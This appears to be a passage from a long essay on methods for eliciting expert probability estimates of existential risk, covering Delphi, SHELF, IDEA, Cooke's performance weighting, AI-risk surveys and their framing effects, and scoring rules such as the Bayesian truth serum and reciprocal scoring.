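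Some topics have no suitable experts. Morgan would ask climate scientists about global temperature 150 years from now if he could tell them how greenhouse gases and other influences would change. He is much less convinced that anyone can usefully estimate the size of the world economy that far ahead. An extinction estimate usually requires judgments about both how the hazard works and what people will do.

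Next, the organisers have to write questions that mean the same thing to everyone. The usual test is to imagine a clairvoyant who knows the whole future but can't guess what the questioner had in mind. If she would have to ask for clarification, the question isn't ready. "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" fails this test because she would have to ask whether a few hundred survivors in a bunker count as extinction, and whether to blame AI for a nuclear war that began when an AI system misread a radar signal. Two experts who agreed about every fact could still give different probabilities because they interpreted the question differently. Causation is especially hard to specify, because even someone who knows everything that will happen may not know what would have happened without AI.

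The answers should be numbers, because people mean very different things by words like "likely". Morgan gives the example of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee, whose members differed by up to four orders of magnitude on the lowest probability that "likely" could cover.

Organisers then train the experts, mainly to reduce overconfidence. They might ask ten practice questions with known answers and show the experts how often the true answer fell outside the range they gave. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of this can teach most people to give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, and that one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves forecasts. But practice on ordinary quantities may not help much with telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. People also tend to fix on the first number they think of, so interviewers often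 ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess.

The experts give their first estimates privately, so that nobody just follows the most senior person in the room. They may still need an interviewer's help. Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. In the end only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

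A questionnaire might have recorded most of the specialists' answers as zero. But a persistent interviewer could talk experts into a view they didn't hold, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened. The specialists refused to let Manheim quote them because they thought even discussing such events could harm their reputations.

Once the estimates are in, organisers show the experts what the others said and why. This can correct misread questions and spread information that only one person had. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a paper on risks to bays in New Zealand, suggests that comparing views can also make people less sure of themselves, which is useful if they started out overconfident. But Beard and colleagues warn that participants may change their answers to avoid conflict, or move to extremes when they come to identify with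 opposing groups. Most protocols therefore have the experts revise their estimates privately too, so that they can correct a mistake without embarrassment or keep an unpopular view without having to defend it.

Combining experts' answers should cancel some individual errors, but it can hide disagreement. If half of a panel puts a risk at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, the average is about 10%, which none of them believes. When experts start from different theories, Morgan often prefers to keep their answers separate and check whether the decision depends on who is right.

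Finally, the organisers record the questions, answers and reasons so that others can check the assumptions behind each figure. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts complained that people could misread the questions. The experts also had no way to say "I don't know", which they thought was very different from ticking "very low confidence". Anyone who saw only the final scores would have missed these complaints. Beard and colleagues think researchers often leave out their uncertainty and reasoning because they fear that admitting uncertainty would make them less credible and that explaining their reasoning would expose their mistakes.

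All these steps are sensible, but there is little evidence for the details. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* combined literature reviews with new experiments, and found that recommendations on almost every choice of method lacked empirical support.

### Four protocols

Delphi is the oldest well-known protocol. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed it in the 1950s. Experts fill in questionnaires over several rounds without ever meeting. Between rounds, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons.

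*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, describes one of the first applications of structured elicitation. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After five questionnaires the range was 167 to 360, so the ratio of highest to lowest had fallen from 100 to about two. Nobody could check the answer, and the narrower range doesn't show whether the experts had learned from one another or just moved towards the middle.

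The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, brings the experts together. Each first writes down a private estimate, typically a median with a range around it. A facilitator turns these into probability curves, displays them and leads a discussion. The group then has to agree on one curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would think after listening to the whole discussion, so members can still hold different beliefs. The discussion makes good use of the experts' arguments, but a forceful speaker can sway the result, which also depends heavily on the facilitator.

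IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers in conservation biology did much to develop it, and some of its developers work on existential risk. Experts research the question and answer privately, discuss their differences openly, and then answer privately again, without being asked to agree. For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the truth lies inside the range. Organisers can then rescale everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 and she is 60% sure that the truth lies between 10 and 40. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of her best guess by 90/60, which gives 5 to 50.

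Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The experts don't need to discuss their answers with each other.

| Protocol | How experts exchange views | How they revise | Where the final figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries | Privately, after each round | Median or average of the last round |
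| SHELF | Discussion with a facilitator | Together | One distribution agreed by the group |
| IDEA | Open discussion | Privately, once | Average of the second estimates |
| Cooke's model | No exchange needed | Usually not at all | Average weighted by seed-question scores |

Organisers can combine these methods, for example by running IDEA and then applying Cooke's weights. Their main choice is whether to trust the experts to work out who is right or to test them.

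### Cooke's arithmetic

For each seed question, an expert states three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s* be the shares of the *N* true answers that actually landed in each interval. The distance between the two is

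*D* = 2*N* · Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where an interval containing no answers adds zero. For a well-calibrated expert, and a large enough *N*, *D* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as *D*. A low score means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly by chance.

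Suppose Ada and Ben each answer ten seed questions. For Ada, one true answer falls below her range, one falls above it, and the other eight split evenly around her medians, so *s* = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The sum is 0.0444, *D* is 0.89, and her score is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because matching the expected shares exactly would require half an answer below the ranges and half an answer above them. For Ben, three true answers fall below his ranges, three fall above them, and the other four split evenly around his medians, so *s* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). *D* is then about 15.0 and his score is about 0.002.

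An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also measures informativeness. For each question, he takes a background range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, with a margin of 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of that range in each of the expert's four intervals, her informativeness is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

averaged over the questions. (For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, he uses a logarithmic scale.) Say the background range runs from 0 to 100 and both experts put their medians at 50. Ada's values of 20, 50 and 80 give her 0.23, while Ben's narrower 40, 50 and 60 give him 1.15.

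An expert's weight is their calibration multiplied by their informativeness, or zero if their calibration is below a cut-off. Organisers often choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. Ada's weight is 0.83 × 0.23, or about 0.19, and Ben's is about 0.002. Without a cut-off, Ada would get about 99% of the total weight, even though Ben is five times as informative. Any cut-off above 0.002 would give her all of it. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

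Calibration therefore matters far more than informativeness, as Cooke intended, but this emphasis also makes the weights very sensitive to chance. However many seed questions there are, a perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts took the test, one would score more than three times as high as the other about a third of the time. The test works well for spotting someone like Ben, but it can't reliably rank experts who are all fairly well calibrated.

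### Whether performance weights predict better

Researchers test a weighted panel by cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the panel on the rest. Scoring it on the same questions that set the weights would overstate its performance.

Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using what Cooke and colleagues describe as 33 professional studies conducted after 2006. For the main comparison, they set the weights on 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

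Colson and Cooke scored the panels by multiplying calibration by informativeness, the same product that determines the weights. The performance-weighted panels won because they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though their calibration scores were about 75% as high. That may be a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable range, but for someone worried about extinction, a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, because the worst outcomes lie outside it.

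Earlier, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen had left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found no reliable advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against performance weights. If an expert did badly on one question, leaving it out raises her weight just when the panel has to predict that question's answer. Leaving out a fifth of the questions has the same problem to some degree, so Colson and Cooke's result may understate the benefit. On the whole, the evidence favours performance weights when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones and informativeness matters, but equal weights are a reasonable default.

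### Seed questions about extinction

Beard and colleagues doubt that this approach suits existential risk, because no one can test an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented events. They consider using short-term questions, such as AI milestones, but see no obvious way to learn how success on those relates to success on long-term questions.

Seed questions could still cover parts of the problem. Experts on pandemics could estimate how many laboratory infections an unpublished audit had found. AI researchers could predict test results that a company had not yet released. Specialists in nuclear risk could estimate how many false alarms appear in a newly opened archive. These would be better than general-knowledge questions because answering them requires judgment about the hazard itself.

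Suppose the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic is the chance that someone releases a suitable pathogen, times the chance that it spreads worldwide, times the chance that no viable group survives. Two experts might agree on the first two factors and differ by a factor of 100 on the third. Seed questions about laboratories and outbreaks would not show who is right, because they don't test judgments about survival. Organisers could give each expert a separate weight for each factor, basing the weights on seed questions where they exist and weighting experts equally elsewhere. That would make the estimates of the first two factors more reliable, but the final answer would still depend on untested judgments about survival.

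Cooke's three values are also too coarse for this purpose. Two people might both give 6, 10 and 12 billion as their 5%, 50% and 95% values for the world's population in 2100, though one thinks extinction has a 1% chance and the other 0.01%. Both chances fit within the 5% that each person assigns to populations below 6 billion.

Asking for a 1% value instead would require far more seed questions. Suppose an expert's 1% values are right, so that the truth falls below them on average once in a hundred questions. She would need to answer 299 questions before the chance of seeing no such cases dropped below 5%. With fewer questions, seeing none wouldn't show whether her 1% values were too low. Few organisers could write 299 good questions, and few experts would answer them all.

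### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent use of Delphi on AI. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, wanted to find out "who needs to do what differently", according to co-author Peter Slattery, quoted by MIT Sloan.

The research team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. It invited some because they had published or attended conferences in the field, and found others through colleagues' nominations, a public form or professional networks. To qualify, a person needed two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team could track responses only for the 826 people it had invited directly or after a nomination, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Of the 272 experts, 102 worked at universities and nine worked at leading AI companies.

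The experts considered 24 categories of risk, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. An earlier MIT project had distilled these categories from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. Each expert rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so 163 people qualified to rate a lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 to rate environmental harm. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but it means that only people who had chosen to study a risk judged it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both this rule and the use of volunteers may have made the panel more worried.

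For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity, and for misaligned AI:

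| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 were still at 5% or more. These figures can't meaningfully be added up, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

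These figures are far higher than the forecasts of AI catastrophe given earlier, mainly because the threshold of a million deaths is much lower. That is about one person in 8,000, and COVID-19 killed several times that many. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2030, which would mean more than 800 million deaths, at 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues argue that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but the platform question they cite covers events that kill as few as 1,000 people or cost $200 billion.

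The clairvoyant would also need to know whether the $100 billion threshold meant one event or the total over five years. In published comments, one expert put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceeded it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. A third asked whether to compare a flawed medical algorithm with a perfect one or with the care that patients would otherwise get. The scale also gave no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Some of the differences among the experts must therefore come from how they read the question.

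The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, at least some generated by AI. They could then change their own ratings, which the organisers had pre-filled from the previous round. Pre-filling saved time but also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged.

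The published report gives no overall figure for how much opinions moved between rounds, but individual comments show that some did. One expert read the others' arguments and changed their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimal" to "high". Others wrote that they stood by their original ratings. These comments don't show whether the panel moved closer together, or whether the 58 people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so others may be able to find out.

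They also didn't apply their test of consensus to the severity estimates. The test, which they used for ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible, required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts mostly agreed on which groups were extremely vulnerable. Even after three rounds, their widest disagreement about severity was over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, the part of the scale that matters most for existential risk. They disagreed especially about risks with no historical precedent.

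### How elicitation compares with other methods

Beard and colleagues rated ten ways of quantifying existential hazards from "very low" to "high" on four criteria: how rigorously each uses the available evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how accessible it is to small research groups, and how useful its results are for making and explaining policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
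| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
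| Surveys with simple averages | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting by performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi, IDEA and similar methods | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a disaster. A Bayesian network is a more flexible version that lets the chance of one failure depend on others. Both can organise experts' judgments as well as data, so they can complement elicitation. Organisers could ask one group of experts for the probability at each branch and use the model to multiply them, which people do badly in their heads.

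Cooke's model falls under "weighting by performance", which Beard and colleagues rate below an ordinary survey for rigour because suitable seed questions are scarce. They accept that it has outperformed simple averages in other fields. The low rating seems fair for a single overall question about extinction, but too harsh for hazards where good seed questions exist for some of the steps. The ratings are also informal judgments, and the evaluators did not always agree.

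Adapting large scientific models got the best ratings on everything except accessibility, but nobody has such a model for AI. All the sources in the review that discussed the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, so for AI the practical choice is mostly among ways of asking people. Beard and colleagues prefer Delphi and IDEA to plain surveys. When they wrote, plain surveys dominated the field, and they knew of no Delphi study that had put a number on existential risk. The MIT study comes closer, but a panel could give a high probability of a million deaths while thinking extinction almost impossible.

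One obstacle is that organisers have to keep busy people involved for weeks or months. Another is that careful work may not get much attention. Beard and colleagues observe that it often seems easier to get people to accept one well-known individual's judgment than a collective judgment that includes that individual's views.

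## Whether an answer reports what the researcher believes

The argument's second premise is that elicitation reveals what experts believe. Suppose an expert gives a 5% probability of human extinction by 2100. She may have thought about it for years and would give the same answer next month, however someone phrased the question. Or she may have had no figure in mind until she was asked, and picked one that sounded suitably small. Her credence is settled if it stays roughly the same when the question's form changes but its meaning doesn't. The survey records 5% in both cases, so her answer alone doesn't show whether her credence is settled.

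An expert who has settled on a probability may still report a different one, perhaps because of who is listening or because she gains nothing by answering carefully.

### Equivalent questions, different answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tested this in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. But the researchers' combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and only in 2116 for occupations.

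The survey assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap is unlikely to come from differences between the respondents. The two versions weren't perfectly matched, though. Respondents who got the occupations version had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded them how much a surgeon does besides surgery. Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It's hard to believe these differences justify a gap of seven decades. More likely, many respondents had no date in mind for either event and worked one out from whatever the wording made them think of.

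The survey also varied its question about extinction. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version asked how likely this outcome was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is just one way AI could cause the outcome, so this probability should be no higher, but the median was 10%. A third version asked about AI advances in general within the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The first and third medians could match because people expect the danger to come within a century or not at all. They could also match if people simply answer 5% when a risk seems small but serious.

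The doubled median exaggerates the difference in answers, because most people answer in round numbers. Suppose 52 of 100 respondents say 5% or less and the other 48 say 10% or more. The median is 5%. If three people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, was only about three percentage points higher in the version about control. Still, a change of wording doubled the median within a single survey, so a reader shouldn't give much weight to a twofold difference between two surveys that asked different questions.

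Sometimes a respondent with a settled belief would give different answers depending on how they read the question. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people who study long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically" less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. One respondent answered 50% but commented that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%. Without the comment, nobody would have known that the 50% included futures in which humanity never builds AI good enough to help it reach its potential.

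### Odds, percentages and round numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it changed how people gave their answers. It first asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, for probabilities as percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same pool of people a list of about ten events with their probabilities, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the experiment in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

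The second estimate of the risk from AI is 600,000 times lower than the first, though nobody had given the respondents any new argument or evidence about AI. The difference would also determine whether the $10 billion safety rule in the earlier example is worth its cost, which it is only if the risk is above 0.1%. The first estimate, 2%, is 20 times higher than that threshold, and the second, 1 in 30 million, is 30,000 times lower.

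The odds people gave may not be closer to what they really think than the higher percentages, because the institute had changed both the answer format and the list of comparisons, and either could have affected the answers. A box marked "%" suggests a whole number between 1 and 99. A list that includes the chance of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million) suggests that tiny numbers are normal. When the institute later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger offers two interpretations, that these people are badly miscalibrated or that they're just trying to say the risk is very low. If the second is right, they believe something like "less likely than anything you've mentioned", which is a ranking and not a probability, so no format could recover a number from them.

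The lower estimate isn't necessarily more sensible. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million claims to be almost certain about what a new technology will do over several decades. To be calibrated, they would have to be wrong only about once in 30 million such judgments, and very few people have grounds for that much confidence about anything so complicated.

Comparisons with familiar events can help when people know something about how the events compare. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely someone in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. She could check her ranking against what she knew about allergies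 and storms, and her estimate against death records, but there are no such records for extinction. Karger suggests studying cases in between, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now, where old data exist but are less relevant.

At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less than the public's did, because many experts have considered these probabilities before and superforecasters work with numbers all the time. But even if the change of format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, an estimate of 3% would become 0.03%. It's also a little worrying that the public's 5% was so close to the 6% that experts gave in the institute's 2022 tournament, because it shows that people can produce an expert-looking percentage without any expertise.

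Even well-informed people attach surprising numbers to their words. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the chance of AI causing human extinction. When asked whether she meant zero, she put the chance, in Karger's paraphrase, at maybe 15%.

Giving respondents a fixed list of answers influences which answer they report. Another 2021 survey of researchers on AI risk offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that having so many low options led people to think low answers were normal. The median answer in that survey was 10%, compared with 30% for a similar question in his own survey, where people could type any number. The surveys also differed in their wording and respondents, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the list of options.

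Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event and offered seven probability bands, the lowest of which was "under 5%". To calculate averages, they counted everyone in that band as 2.5%. Someone who thought the risk was 4% would therefore have counted the same as someone who thought it was 1 in 30 million, and no audience, however sceptical, could have averaged below 2.5%.

People who can write any number still tend to round to 1%, 5% or 10%. Rounding hardly matters near the middle of the scale, where 50% and 52% lead to much the same decisions, but near the bottom it can hide large differences. Someone who answers 1% may believe 0.7%, or may believe one in a million and think of 1% as the smallest number anyone writes down. Suppose 100 people all think a risk is 1 in 10,000, and 20 of them round it up to 1% while the others round it down to zero. The mean is then 0.2%, which is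 twenty times the figure they all believe, and the median is zero.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want forecasters to practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before they answer questions about real risks, and to use scales that can express such small numbers. Researchers can test this kind of training with rare events whose frequencies are known. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in an experiment led by Atanasov, some formats had already proved more accurate than others for low probabilities, though with only a few hundred participants so far.

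### What people are willing to say

One person in the online discussion of Bensinger's results described unintentionally lowering their own probability estimates. After two conversations with people they thought would be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), they noticed that they had given uncharacteristically low probabilities of it arriving within ten years. In a survey the year before, which they thought was anonymous, they had given their honest figures but felt odd putting 65% on things they expected reputable colleagues to put at only 10%.

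This is one person's memory, and it concerns when AI will arrive, not whether it will kill everyone, but a similar pressure plausibly applies to extinction. Bensinger pointed out that researchers sound like sober scientists if they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like doomsday prophets if they call it likely. He also thought some pessimists might keep quiet for fear of starting a panic.

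If pressure like this generally pushed estimates down, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than estimates people publish under their own names. Bensinger's survey did produce higher numbers than most published estimates. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions got notably lower answers than his. So the comparison shows little except that anonymity isn't the only thing that affects the estimates.

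Pressure can also push estimates up. Bensinger warned that people who knew where he worked, or knew that he thought the risk was high, might have leaned towards his view. The problem is more obvious in the survey by the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Kestin, who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. He and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after, and matched 89 people who answered both times.

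The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they were answering on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the level of their answers is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The changes are more interesting, though Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, even in an anonymous poll. But everyone in the room faced roughly the same pressure, and those who said they already knew the subject changed their answers less.

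| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

People familiar with the subject and people unfamiliar with it had started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates had room to rise but didn't. This fits the idea that people's credences settle as they learn more about a subject, although ten self-described experts are very few, and the wide bands would hide small changes. Experts may also just be harder for a speaker to persuade. The result is a reason to trust that experts mean what they say, but a settled credence can still be wrong.

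Long-range forecasts carry another temptation, because the forecaster will probably never have to face the result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts over long periods but not over short ones. They think this is what one would expect if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed. A more charitable explanation is that these participants expect AI progress to be exponential. They would then honestly make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later, since an exponential curve looks almost flat at the beginning. The pattern is consistent with both explanations.

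### Why scoring rules reward honesty, and why they fail for extinction

When an outcome will soon be known, organisers can make shading expensive. Take the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*. She expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on her belief, so her answer can't change it. The first term is zero if she states her real credence and positive otherwise, so honesty minimises her expected penalty. If she believes 10%, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she says so and 0.0964 if she says 2% to sound reasonable.

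Some plausible scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%. Anyone who thought an event less likely than not would minimise their expected penalty by saying 0%.

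Even the Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to report very small probabilities honestly. A forecaster who believes 0.1% but writes 1% adds only 0.000081 to her expected penalty. If each point were worth $100, this tenfold exaggeration would cost her less than one cent on average. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Relative to the penalty for answering 50%, this rule penalizes the exaggeration about 30 times as heavily as the Brier score does, but it still can't be applied until the outcome is known.

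Extinction would leave nobody to impose the penalty, so the forecaster only has to care about the case in which humanity survives. Her expected penalty becomes

(1 − *q*)*p*².

If a forecaster receives a Brier score only if she survives, her expected penalty is lowest when she gives extinction a probability of *p* = 0, whatever she believes. Some Metaculus users have joked about entering low numbers for this reason.

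Paying the forecaster first doesn't solve the problem. Leaving interest aside, someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance by 2100 should accept $90 today in return for a promise to repay $100 if humanity survives, while someone who thinks it has a 2% chance should want $98. But spread over 74 years, the difference between the two prices amounts to only about 0.1 percentage points of interest a year. Disagreement about future interest rates, or about whether the debtor's heirs would pay, would far outweigh it.

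If a catastrophe leaves survivors, there are still people to pay, but the money may come too late to matter. At 5% interest, $10 payable in 2100 is worth about 27 cents today. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the tournament's short-range questions. The institute couldn't see how to make anyone care about a payment in 2100.

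### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

One substitute uses other people's answers in place of the outcome. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Let *x*ₖ be the share who actually choose answer *k*, and let *ȳ*ₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A respondent who chooses *k* and predicts the shares *y*ⱼ scores

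ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ),

where α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The first part is positive if the respondent's answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

This is supposed to make people answer honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a large panel has to say whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. Everyone starts out thinking that either 70% or 30% of the panel would honestly say yes, with equal probability. A panelist who would honestly say yes treats her own view as a sample of one, so she now puts 70% on the first possibility and predicts that 58% will say yes (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). By the same reasoning, a panelist who would honestly say no predicts 42%.

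Suppose everyone answers honestly and 70% say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 53%, so "yes" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.70/0.53), or about 0.28. "No" gets 30% against a prediction of about 46%, and scores −0.43. If only 30% had said yes, these two scores would swap. Before seeing the results, the panelist who believes yes can therefore expect a score of about 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.07 if she says so, and 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 0.28 = −0.22 if she lies.

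Under Prelec's method, a minority view can score well if more people hold it than the group expected. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Frank and colleagues showing that the method makes people more honest in online surveys.

Surveys about extinction fit the method's assumptions poorly, though. The method needs people to start from the same expectations about the group and to learn about it from their own opinions in the same way. If everyone has already read a poll showing that 30% of the field would say yes, everyone predicts 30%, the ratio is 1, and both answers score ln 1 = 0, so the respondent gains nothing from honesty. The method also doesn't reward accuracy, so a panel of astrologers could score very well by answering honestly about next year's disasters.

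### Rewarding predictions of another group

Karger, Monrad and their co-authors, who included Tetlock, wanted a method that would reward careful work as well. In reciprocal scoring, organisers choose forecasters with strong records, split them into independent groups, and ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. A simple version pays

*A* − *B*(*f* − *m*)²,

where *f* is the person's forecast, *m* is the other group's median, and *A* and *B* set the size of the prize. Suppose the prize is $100 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of error. If the other group's median is 2%, a forecaster who wrote 2% earns $100, one who wrote 5% earns $91, and one who wrote 10% earns $36. The organisers can pay them the same day, even for a question about 2100.

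A forecaster who thinks the other group is skilled and honest should expect its median to be near the truth, so her best guess at the truth is also her best guess at the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

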